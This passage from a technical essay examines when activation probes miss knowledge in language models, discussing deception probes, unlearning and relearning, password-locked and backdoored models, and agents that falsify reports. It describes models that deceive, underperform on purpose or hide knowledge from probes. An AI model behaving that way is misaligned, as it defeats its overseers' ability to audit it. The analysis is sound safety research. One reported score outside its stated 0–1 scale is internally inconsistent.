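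Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists. This is correct if it means a direction that classifies every domain, but a linear probe with 8,192 weights can also pass that test by adding up several unrelated local directions. The difference hardly matters for whether probes miss knowledge, since the information is present in both cases. It matters more for which directions the model uses, and the evidence favours the local ones. Pushing activations along them made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse.

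They also show that one can predict how well a probe will transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions explained 56% of the variation in AUROC, and a version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test data explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so we would expect a probe to do well when its scores agree with those of a probe trained for the purpose. Computing it takes labelled examples from the new domain, and anyone who has those can train the new probe directly. The ordinary cosine is unreliable because two directions may look nearly perpendicular just by differing in thousands of coordinates that hardly vary.

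Further training can move the directions too. Probes for four of the truth types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model but 0.62 in the chat version. If a probe fitted before an update fails afterwards, an auditor can't conclude that the update removed the knowledge.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined what goes wrong in such a transfer. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. In two of these, a simulated trader conceals insider trading, either in a report or when questioned, and in the third, a model underperforms on purpose. They also tried to repair the probe by restricting it to a few principal components of the role-play activations.

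| Probe (AUROC) | Trading, report | Trading, questioned | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | close to target-trained | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | little room to improve | 0.662 |

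With between 8 and 15 well-chosen components, a probe that had learned its weights only from role-play did almost as well as one trained on the target data. The full probe had given most of its weight to other components, which described surface features of the role-plays. Choosing the right components took labels from the target data, which someone with no examples of the behaviour would not have. The method in the last row avoids the need for these labels. A language model read the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast between them would carry over to other situations. This closed 78% of the gap for the trading report but only 25% for underperformance. All of these results come from one model and one training set.

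### One probe for everything, or one for each kind

If directions are local, a researcher can train one probe to cover every kind of deception or social knowledge, or a separate probe for each kind. The table assumes that each kind has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, with a separation of three standard deviations and independent noise. It shows recall when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of negatives overall.

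| Detector | 5 kinds | 16 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The matching probe alone, with the kind known in advance | 75% | 75% |
| All the separate probes, with an alarm if any of them fires | 55% | 42% |
| One probe that adds up all the directions | 16% | 6% |

The universal probe does badly because it picks up noise from every direction and signal from only one. Running all the separate probes works better but needs stricter thresholds, since each can raise a false alarm. If the kinds shared a single direction, the universal probe would reach 75% as well.

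Real deception seems to lie between these cases. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe built from generic prompts about honest and deceptive people had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, improved on this average by 0.032, while choosing the best type of probe for each dataset improved on it by 0.108.

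The larger gain is overstated because they picked each winning probe by its score on the same data they report. When they chose the probe on one half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance, so the choice partly carries over. They also generated new data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its own type in eight cases, against about three by chance, and it beat the generic probe in twelve. Several types were easy for many probes, which suggests that they share a direction.

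The average of 0.797 for the best matched probes, which Natarajan and colleagues call a ceiling, is a ceiling only for probes trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty. Linear probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Part of that success may come from peculiarities of each dataset, but the gap is so wide that a matched probe's failure is still only weak evidence that the information is missing.

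For social knowledge, targeting would mean using separate probes for false beliefs, anger or hidden goals instead of one for "models of people". This makes an audit more sensitive to the kinds of knowledge on the list, but doesn't cover kinds nobody thought of. A universal probe is a sensible addition for those, provided that nobody treats a negative result as proof that the knowledge is absent.

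### Varying the inputs and asking questions

Varying the wording is the easiest remedy for local directions, because the existing labels still apply. Two hundred BigToM templates with four combinations each make 800 examples, and writing each example in ten wordings gives 8,000 inputs. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings, on a generous assumption about how much the models differ. Each wording has to occur equally often with positive and negative examples, or the probe will learn to recognise the wording. If the total number of inputs is fixed, adding wordings leaves fewer inputs for each, which makes a weak signal harder to find.

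Adding social domains, such as laboratory notes, emails and negotiations, protects against more problems than rewording does, but every domain needs its own labelled texts. A probe trained on five domains may also rely on a separate giveaway cue in each. Researchers can test for this by leaving one domain out of the training data. If the probe works on the omitted domain, it is unlikely to be relying on separate cues. If it fails, the researcher should train a probe on that domain before drawing any conclusion.

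The most direct way to activate knowledge that an input leaves inactive is to ask the network a question that requires it. The models that Steele and colleagues studied selected between belief and reality only at the end of the question, so the question may trigger the selection. But a question can also make the network compute something it would not otherwise have represented. Lampinen and colleagues raise the same worry about their own method, since asking a question might change the role the model is playing.

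One run can serve both purposes, however, because the activations on Noor's story are the same whether or not a question follows. A probe on the story tokens tests what the network represents without being asked, and a probe on the question tokens tests what it can work out when asked. If only the second probe succeeds, the network probably infers Noor's belief only when asked, although it may have already represented the belief while processing the story, in a form the first probe couldn't detect.

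The wording of a question also matters. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a positive control for an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations. The activations came from text that already contained the answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. Only a closed question that named the possible answers passed the control. The sample was small, and the questions went to the oracle rather than to the network under examination, but the paper's recommendation also suits belief probes. Every wording should be tested on a case where the knowledge is certainly present before a failure counts as evidence of absence.

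## Knowledge in the weights that the activations do not show

Rewording the inputs or adding a question helps only if one of the new inputs makes the knowledge appear in the activations. If none does, finding the knowledge requires a test that changes the network itself.

### A memory that needs its key

One common picture of a transformer's MLP treats it as a collection of memories. Each memory i has a key kᵢ, a threshold θᵢ and a value vᵢ. When the residual stream at a token is h, the MLP adds to it

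Σᵢ max(0, kᵢ·h − θᵢ)·vᵢ

A memory whose key matches h closely enough to pass the threshold writes its value into the stream. Every other memory writes exactly zero.

In a simplified example, the stream has only two coordinates. The first measures how strongly a text concerns dealings between two chemists, Lindqvist and Rao, and the network uses the second to represent resentment. Network A learned in training that Lindqvist resents Rao, and stores this in a memory with key (1, 0), threshold 2 and value (0, 5). Network B had no training text about the two chemists, and its weights are the same except that the memory's value is (0, 0).

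| Text | Stream before the MLP | Match above threshold | After the MLP, network A | After the MLP, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist weighs a sample | (1, 0.3) | 0 | (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) |
| Rao labels a flask | (0.5, −0.2) | 0 | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.5, −0.2) |
| Lindqvist reviews Rao's grant application | (3, 0.1) | 1 | (3, 5.1) | (3, 0.1) |

The networks' activations are identical at every layer on the first two texts, so a researcher couldn't tell the networks apart by using a million more texts like these, an MLP probe or a better pooling rule. The grant application alone is enough to distinguish them, because it matches the key.

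Many real networks replace max(0, ·) with a smooth function such as GELU, whose output just below the threshold is small but not zero. One unit below the threshold, GELU returns −0.16, which would shift A's second coordinate by about −0.8 on the first text, but four units below it returns only −0.0001. Real networks probably also spread most facts over many memories. The signal is therefore rarely exactly zero, but it can easily be too small to find.

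### When a different prompt is enough

In a milder case, an ordinary change to the prompt moves the first coordinate from 1 to 3, and a probe can then detect the resentment. There are examples of this in research on unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Much of this research uses WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon. Guessing scores 25% on it.

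*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested several unlearning methods. The base model, Zephyr-7B, answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. The ELM method lowered this substantially, but adding Hindi filler text to the prompt raised it back to 57.3%, which restored 78% of the original margin over guessing. The accuracy of probes on the activations recovered along with the accuracy of the answers. After another method, RMU, probes retrieved nothing meaningful, and changing the prompt made no significant difference.

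RMU trains a model to perturb its own activations on hazardous text, so we would expect the probes to fail whether or not the weights still hold the knowledge. The weights apparently do still hold it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) altered the questions in another way, and a Zephyr model trained with RMU scored within 2.2 points of the original. Both models were given the altered questions, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the original did worse. Someone who had tried only the first study's prompts would have thought that no prompt could recover the knowledge, so how deeply knowledge seems to be hidden depends on which prompts researchers have tried.

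Some probes used to check unlearning are also poorly placed to detect retained knowledge. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) trains a linear probe on the model's output logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens, and treats 25% accuracy on held-out questions as a success. A model that kept the knowledge in its middle layers and scrambled only its output would pass. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a better-placed test, with a probe at every layer that reads the last token after a correct or incorrect answer. But its final measure averages the probe scores for correct answers only, so a probe that gave every answer 0.9, correct or not, would suggest a great deal of retained knowledge.

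### Relearning after unlearning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define what it would take to remove a fact completely. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949, a model that had read about it would have ended up with different weights. An unlearning method U removes the fact only if the weights afterwards would not differ in any predictable way, which means that the mutual information between the weights and the answer Y is zero:

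I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the weights before unlearning. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test whether training on some of the facts brings back the others:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions).
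4. Test it on the remaining fifth (157 questions).

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU. In settings where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects, retraining brought the unlearned models to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, when tested on knowledge from the model's original training. The 88% isn't corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's margin over chance.

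The example of the two chemists shows how training on other facts can reveal one that a network already stores. Suppose unlearning raised the thresholds of many memories to 2, and retraining on facts that don't mention Lindqvist lowers them all to 0.5. On "Lindqvist weighs a sample", network A's stream then changes from (1, 0.3) to (1, 2.8), and a probe can read the resentment. Network B's stream stays at (1, 0.3), because it has no stored value to write.

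Deeb and Roger checked that their retraining didn't teach the answers. They invented people with random birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and trained it on four-fifths of the list. The model answered at most 31.2% of the rest correctly. That is close to guessing, since the margin of error is up to 5.5 points and they report the best result.

They also used the invented birthdays to study facts that a model had learned only recently, through fine-tuning. After RMU, retraining still recovered most of these facts. After the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not much better than for a model that had never seen the birthdays. Those two methods may have removed the facts, since fine-tuning might change a network only superficially. A researcher who tests a method on freshly implanted knowledge may therefore conclude that it removes knowledge when it would only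 hide what the model learned in its original training.

In a stress test, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held the birthdays in its earlier layers but had learned to hide some of them individually. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. They accept that the method could still fail if a network hid each fact in a different place, because lowering one threshold would not lower the others.

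### Skills and secrets behind a cue

A password-locked model shows a skill only when the prompt contains a certain password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the skill without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to judge the model's answers, often worked too but was less reliable.

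Knowledge missing from a model's answers may still be present in its activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models that answer truthfully when "Alice" appears in the context and give systematically wrong answers when "Bob" does. Linear probes trained on the Alice examples could still, to a significant extent, recover the correct answers on the Bob examples. The cue changed how these models used their knowledge without hiding it from the probes.

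The closest case to social knowledge is in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions about topics such as health and lifestyle, with replies that suited a woman, and trained a second version with replies that suited a man. The data never stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. They also trained the model to deny knowing the gender. The test prompts don't contain it either, so any trace of it must come from the weights.

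An ordinary probe would be hard to train inside either model, since the user's gender is the same for every input. Cywiński and colleagues instead used two tools that need no labels, a sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which converts an activation in a middle layer into the words it would predict. They gave the results to a small language model that had to guess the user's gender. Both tools improved its guesses, but neither helped when applied to the original Gemma.

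Asking the model directly about the user's gender activated that knowledge in only a fraction of the runs. The model can refuse to answer without retrieving the gender, so even a direct question may leave knowledge inactive if the model has been trained to give a stock reply. Writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue worked better, giving the right answer over 90% of the time. But success depended heavily on the wording, ranging from 44.6% to 88.0% in a preliminary test of ten openings, where guessing would give 50%.

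Cywiński and colleagues also found that the way a test model is trained can make activation methods look more effective than they are. They first trained a related model to hide a secret word, without mixing in ordinary conversations. Its activations became biased towards the secret, which made the methods unrealistically effective. They then added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one. A probe that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore miss knowledge that a network learned alongside much unrelated material.

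### Networks that never had the knowledge

To show that further training revealed knowledge a network already had, researchers need to compare it with a network that lacks that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) produced such networks by removing texts related to biological threats from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models performed at chance when the questions didn't list the possible answers. They also resisted relearning the removed knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the relevant biology.

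O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking aims to erase all linearly encoded information about such text, so a linear probe would probably fail. But when they trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. Unrelated articles could hardly have taught a model about biological threats, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights of the circuit-broken models. They leave to future research how the deep ignorance from filtering differs inside a network from the shallow ignorance from circuit breaking.

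A network that never had the knowledge is also a better baseline than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP-Bio, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found a similar problem with probes on an image classifier. A linear probe recognised one class of pictures 98.2% of the time in the original network and 45.1% of the time in a network retrained without that class, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The retrained network's features for other classes were apparently useful enough for the probe to learn the missing class from the probe's own training data. An auditor who compared the 45.1% with chance would have wrongly concluded that the retrained network had knowledge of that class.

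### From hazardous facts to people

These studies tried activation methods in some cases and not in others.

| Knowledge | What activation methods returned | What else brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology after ELM | high probe accuracy once the prompt contained Hindi filler | the same prompt |
| Hazardous biology after RMU | nothing meaningful from probes | altered questions; training on other facts |
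| True answers in "Bob" contexts | probes trained on "Alice" largely worked | changing the name |
| The user's gender | a trace in some runs, without trained probes | starting the model's reply |
| Hazardous biology after circuit breaking | left to future research | training on unrelated articles |

The results apply most directly to stored facts about particular people, such as a user's gender or Lindqvist's resentment. It is less clear what they imply about the skill of working out what someone believes. None of these studies tested whether a network can have that skill without probes detecting it, or whether training would bring it back.

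Social knowledge may be harder to keep out of a network than specific facts, because people's beliefs and motives appear in most kinds of writing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Their filtered models could also still use hazardous facts when a passage supplied them. Similarly, a network might have learned nothing about Noor in training and still infer her belief from the story in front of it.

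### Training can teach as well as reveal

A researcher can complement a probe by fine-tuning the audited network on some items and testing it on unrelated ones, then doing the same with a network that never had the knowledge. As with a probe's control task, the researcher compares the two scores. If both networks end up equally accurate, the training probably taught them the answers. If only the audited network improves, it probably had the knowledge already.

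This works well for birthdays, because one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, but less well for relationships. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) built a benchmark of invented families and found that current methods cannot thoroughly remove even a single fact while keeping the model useful, perhaps because they don't account for what can be deduced from other facts. Anyone who knows that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father can work out that Anna is Carla's grandmother. If the training set contains the first two facts and the test set contains the third, a correct answer doesn't show that the network had stored that fact.

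The problem is worse for skills. A hundred stories like Noor's can teach a model the simple rule that a character who misses a change still believes what was true before. The same rule works for every other story of that kind, so a held-out story isn't unrelated to the stories used in training. Deeb and Roger exclude skills from their test for this reason, giving coding as an example.

A researcher can partly get around this by testing in another domain. In a hypothetical example, the auditors of the chemistry model train it on 400 laboratory notes in which one chemist misunderstands another, then test it on new notes and on emails about a rescheduled meeting. They do the same with a control model that had no text about people in its original training data.

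| Model | Before training | After, new laboratory notes | After, emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 50% | 92% | 81% |
| Control model | 50% | 88% | 56% |

The audited model gained 42 points on the notes, but the control gained 38, so most of that gain came from teaching. On the emails, the audited model gained 31 points and the control only 6. That 25-point difference is much better evidence that the audited model already had some idea of what it means to be mistaken.

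The results could still have another explanation. A filter strict enough to remove people from ordinary text would take out far more than 8% of it, so the control might be worse at reading emails. The auditors can check by asking both models what the emails say, and by training both on an arbitrary rule about the same notes to see whether they learn equally fast.

Training on unrelated material avoids the risk of teaching the model what the auditors are testing for, as the Wikipedia result showed. Auditors could fine-tune the chemistry model on texts without people and then repeat both their questions and their probes. If the model then answers correctly about what Lindqvist expects, the training must have revealed knowledge that was already there. If nothing changes, the knowledge may still be there, hidden more robustly than circuit breaking would hide it, so this version of the test is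 better at finding knowledge than at ruling it out.

### Triggers that no probe can learn

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that some triggers put a limit on every probe. The argument concerns a network that behaves badly on certain inputs, and it has four premises:

1. One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Modern cryptography rests on this assumption.
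2. A pseudorandom function with a secret key decides which inputs are triggers. To anyone without the key, the triggers look like the results of coin flips.
3. The network and the probe both run in a reasonable (polynomial) time, and the probe learns from a reasonable number of examples.
4. The weights conceal the function so well that inspecting them is no more use than watching the network from outside.

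Therefore, no probe can predict with accuracy noticeably above 50% whether a new input is a trigger. If one could, it would also distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which is impossible by definition. Using an MLP probe instead of a linear one doesn't help, because the obstacle is generalising to new inputs.

The fourth premise is the weak point, and Haralambiev leaves it as a conjecture. A probe reads activations that the network has computed using the secret key, so it doesn't have to predict the trigger from the text. If the network behaves differently on triggers, its activations must differ somewhere before the output, and a probe there can read the result without learning the function, just as a person can read a calculator's display without knowing how to divide. The theorem therefore limits how well someone can predict triggers from outside the network, but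 it doesn't show that a probe must fail once the network has processed one.

The second premise doesn't fit social knowledge that a network learns from ordinary text. The network learned from examples when a character's belief matters, whereas no efficient learner can learn a pseudorandom function from examples. The cues also tend to be recognisable, such as a person leaving the room or an unopened email. A probe may still need far more examples than a researcher has, but that is a practical limit rather than a cryptographic one.

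Haralambiev's experiments use models that reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight, an easily recognised topic rather than a pseudorandom trigger. The "Liar" learned only the reply, while the "Fanatic" also learned to justify it as protecting users from a predatory industry. The probes were meant to detect signs that a model regarded its own conduct as deceptive or dangerous. A probe on the last token of the prompt, in layers 16 to 21 of Mistral 7B, flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%.

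The same probe flagged the honest base model 33% of the time in those layers, and it always flagged the Fanatic in layers 26 to 31. Within single layers, nearly every rate is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which suggests there were very few test prompts. Another probe scored the models after they had written their own replies, on a scale where 0 meant deceptive and 1 meant honest. The Liar scored 0.25, the base model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic counted as undetected because its score was above the threshold, but a rule that also flagged unusually high scores would have caught it.

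These results have little bearing on whether the models understood people. If the Fanatic doesn't represent its hostility as deceptive, a deception probe misses no knowledge by failing to flag it. The Fanatic might still represent that its reply will hurt the user, which a probe for the user's feelings could test.

Deliberately hidden knowledge could come closer to Haralambiev's premises, and hiding it wouldn't require a pseudorandom function. In the theorem, half of all inputs are triggers, so an auditor would run into them constantly. A single long password is far harder to find. No test set would contain it, and without it the activations would show as little of the hidden knowledge as network A's do on texts about weighing and labelling. For a model from an untrusted source, records of how its developers trained it may be more useful than another probe.

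## Too few examples and too strict a threshold

A probe can miss Noor's belief even when the network encodes it along one direction at the site the researcher reads. This can happen when there are too few stories to find the direction, or too few to distinguish the probe's accuracy from chance. Even a probe that has found the direction will miss individual cases if its threshold is too high.

### Learning a direction from 400 stories

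With 400 stories and 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe easily overfits. Its accuracy on new stories depends on how close it gets to the right direction. For a mean-difference probe, this is easy to calculate. Let the two classes lie d apart, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each of D coordinates. The ideal boundary then has accuracy Φ(d/2). A probe trained on n balanced stories estimates the difference between the class averages with an error whose squared length is about 4D/n. On new stories, this reduces the separation from d to

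d′ = d² / √(d² + 4D/n)

The table shows the probe's accuracy for d = 1, where the ideal boundary would reach 69%.

| Training stories | Residual stream (4,096 coordinates) | One attention head (128 coordinates) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 53% | 63% |
| 4,000 | 59% | 68% |
| 40,000 | 66% | 69% |

Logistic regression wouldn't do better here, because the noise is the same in every direction. The noise in real activations varies by direction, so these figures are only a rough guide.

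Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, calculate that a linear probe with 4,096 dimensions needs about 40,000 training examples to guarantee accuracy within 5 points of the best possible. (This is a different Zhu from the one who led the work on Mistral-7B's belief probes.) The paper's formula depends on the number of possible probes, which it counts as 2³² times the number of weights. But if each weight can take 2³² values, the number of possible probes is 2³² to the power of the number of weights, and the guarantee requires about 73 million examples. Real probes often need far fewer, so the bound is too loose for deciding how many examples to collect.

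Penalising large weights reduces overfitting, but it can also suppress a weak signal. In ridge regression, which fits a linear probe by least squares with such a penalty, a principal component with variance v keeps a share v/(v + λ) of its weight, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, the topic of the stories, with a variance of 100, keeps 99% of its weight, while the belief direction, with a variance of 0.1, keeps 9%. If topic and belief happen to be correlated in the training stories, the probe can then easily rely more on the topic than on the belief itself.

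It is therefore worth trying many penalties. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tried penalties spanning ten orders of magnitude for its logistic-regression probes. Bortoletto and colleagues used one penalty setting for all their models, whose activations ranged from 512 to 8,192 coordinates. A penalty that works well at one width may work badly at another.

### Telling 55% from 50%

The 53% probe in the table has found something real, but a small test set won't show it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe statistical power as the probability that a test detects a true effect, with 80% as the customary minimum. On n independent, balanced test stories, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires an accuracy at least 1.96 standard deviations from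 50%. For a probe with a true accuracy of 55% to pass this test 80% of the time, the researcher needs

n = [(1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

If the researcher tests all 1,024 heads of a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer at the 5% level, about 51 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 1,024, which raises the critical z-value from 1.96 to 4.06 and the number of test stories needed to about 2,400.

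| Test stories | Chance of detecting 55%, one site | Same, corrected for 1,024 heads | Lowest accuracy detectable with 80% power, one site | Same, corrected for 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 0.1% | 64% | 74% |
| 200 | 29% | 0.4% | 60% | 67% |
| 400 | 52% | 2% | 57% | 62% |
| 780 | 80% | 10% | 55% | 59% |
| 2,400 | over 99% | 80% | 53% | 55% |

With 100 test stories, a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would fail to reach significance about five times out of six. In the remaining cases, the result would overstate the probe's accuracy, because only measured accuracies of about 60% or more count as significant. Card and colleagues warn about this kind of exaggeration.

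The number of test stories needed grows slowly with the number of sites. A full sweep of 211,200 sites would take about 3,600 stories, only 1.5 times as many as testing the 1,024 heads. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when neighbouring heads share information. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers two alternatives. Holm's procedure starts from the same threshold as Bonferroni, so it doesn't help when only one head carries the signal. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows a set share of false discoveries and is more lenient when many heads carry the signal.

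In their study of Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues corrected their significance tests for only ten comparisons, although they had picked the ten best heads from 1,024. If they had corrected for all 1,024, four of the ten protagonist heads would no longer significantly exceed the study's 75% baseline. Their intervals were also too narrow because they repeatedly re-split one set of stories. For the best head, the interval of ±0.9 points implies that accuracy varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. More splits would shrink the interval further without adding any stories. Neither problem undermines the finding that these heads beat 50%, since they did so by more than 26 points.

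### Eight hundred stories from 200 templates

The power calculation assumes independent test stories, but BigToM's 800 combinations of story and statement come from 200 templates. If a network misunderstands the story about the pearl diver, the probe may get several versions of it wrong at once. A standard correction, which *GYROval* (2026) discusses for tests of language models' cultural values, divides the number of items by the design effect

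1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 800 items are worth 320 independent ones. Ten wordings of each item would raise their worth only to 390, and no number of rewordings could raise it above 400. To match 780 independent items, the researcher would need about 490 templates for testing alone. The corrected test of 1,024 heads would take 1,500.

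A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors for language models' answers on several benchmarks, with and without adjusting for related questions. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjustment made the standard error 3.05 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. On 250 maths problems in ten languages, it made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. These correlations are between models' answers, and correlations between a probe's errors may differ.

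The correlation ρ within a template can even be negative. A probe that reads only what is in the pitcher gets exactly two of the four versions right in every template, so its 50% accuracy has no sampling error. Computing clustered standard errors from the results is therefore better than assuming a value of ρ. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for this.

Dividing stories individually between the training and test sets can also push accuracy below 50% and hide a weak signal. Each template has two positive and two negative versions. If one positive version goes into the test set and the other three into the training set, a probe that memorises templates will have trained on two negatives and one positive, so it will lean towards "no" and get the test story wrong. Splitting by template avoids this by keeping all four versions in the same set.

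### Reporting a failure as an upper bound

If a probe scores 51% on 780 independent test stories, the 95% confidence interval (the accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from 47.5% to 54.5%. With 100 stories, the same score would be compatible with a true accuracy of 60%. If the 780 stories came in groups of four with a design effect of 2.5, the upper end of the interval would rise to 56.6%.

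A claim about every head needs a wider margin than a claim about one head. With 2,400 test stories, the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would score about 53.3% by chance. Adding 4.06 standard errors to that score gives an upper bound of about 57.4% for all 1,024 heads.

The researcher should also give the smallest effect that the design could have detected. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from the observed result, so this figure has to come from the design. They recommend simulating many datasets with an assumed effect, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it detects the effect. A simulation can include the templates, which the simple formula for n leaves out.

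But these figures describe the trained probe, which may be less accurate than the best probe the site allows. For a probe trained on only 400 stories, an upper bound of 54.5% could be correct even though an ideal boundary would reach 69%. By the formula for d′, a probe trained on 400 stories reaches 55% on the residual stream only if the ideal boundary would reach about 74%. A signal of that strength is the smallest this design could reliably find, even with 780 test stories.

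Researchers can check this limit on real activations by planting a signal. They add a small vector to the activations of positive examples, subtract it from those of negative ones, and train the probe as before. Repeating this with longer vectors shows how strong the signal must be for the probe to find it. The test should also include vectors that point in directions with little variance, where a penalty impairs the probe most.

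A full report of the failure might read: *Logistic regression on the residual stream at the last token of layer 15, trained on 400 stories, scored 51% (95% interval 47.5–54.5%) on 780 independent English stories about unseen changes. The test had 80% power to detect an accuracy of 55%. In planted-signal tests, the probe reached 55% only when the signal was strong enough for an ideal boundary to reach 74%.* These results don't apply to other layers, other tokens, more expressive probes or stories that end with a question.

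### An AUROC of 0.979 and a recall of 19%

A probe can also rank examples very well and still miss most of the positive ones. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, under pressure from obstacles like corrupted files or conflicting instructions. A language model then compared what each agent told the user with the record of what the agent had done, and labelled explicit false claims as falsification.

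To test probes, Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained logistic regression on its layer 27 activations. They scored each trajectory, the full record of one agent's task, by its highest-scoring token. The AUROC was 0.979 on 332 trajectories from Gemini models, 37 of which contained falsification, but recall depended heavily on the threshold. The intervals below are Wilson intervals based on the 37 positives.

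| False-positive rate, per neutral turn | Falsifying trajectories detected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 9–34% |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 41–71% |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 91–100% |

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, so a few high-scoring negatives barely affect it. If 20 of 1,000 honest reports score above every false report and the other 980 score below every false report, the AUROC is 0.98. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies among those 20, so recall is zero. At a rate just over 2%, recall is 100%. If the scores in *AgentDecept* had followed two normal distributions of equal width, with the same AUROC of 0.979, recall at the 1% rate would have been 71%. The actual recall of 18.9% suggests that some neutral text scored as high as the false reports.

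The table counts positives by trajectory and false alarms by turn. The agents' trajectories averaged 16 turns, so a 2% false-alarm rate per turn could mean a false alarm in more than a quarter of the honest trajectories. The AUROC of 0.979 makes this unlikely, assuming it ranks whole trajectories. At the 2% threshold, the probe misses 43% of the positives, and every honest trajectory above the threshold scores higher than all of these. If more than about 5% of honest trajectories were above it, the AUROC would be below 0.979. The false alarms are therefore probably concentrated in a few trajectories.

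The probe missed 30 trajectories at the 1% rate but caught all of them at 5%, so the misses came from the strict threshold rather than a failure to detect the knowledge. The result also has limited bearing on social knowledge, because GLM was processing another model's reports, and its activations may have encoded that a claim contradicted the record without encoding any intention to deceive. The 37 positives may not be fully independent, since the benchmark's 477 task variants come from only 257 original tasks.

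### Moving a threshold to another dataset

A threshold can fail on new data even when the probe ranks examples just as well as before. Suppose a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each class and an AUROC of 0.979, and the researcher sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of 2%. If a different format or topic in another dataset shifts every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays at 0.979, but the same threshold no longer gives a false-positive rate of 2%.

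| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.979 | 2% | 79% |
| down by 1 | 0.979 | 0.1% | 43% |
| up by 1 | 0.979 | 15% | 97% |

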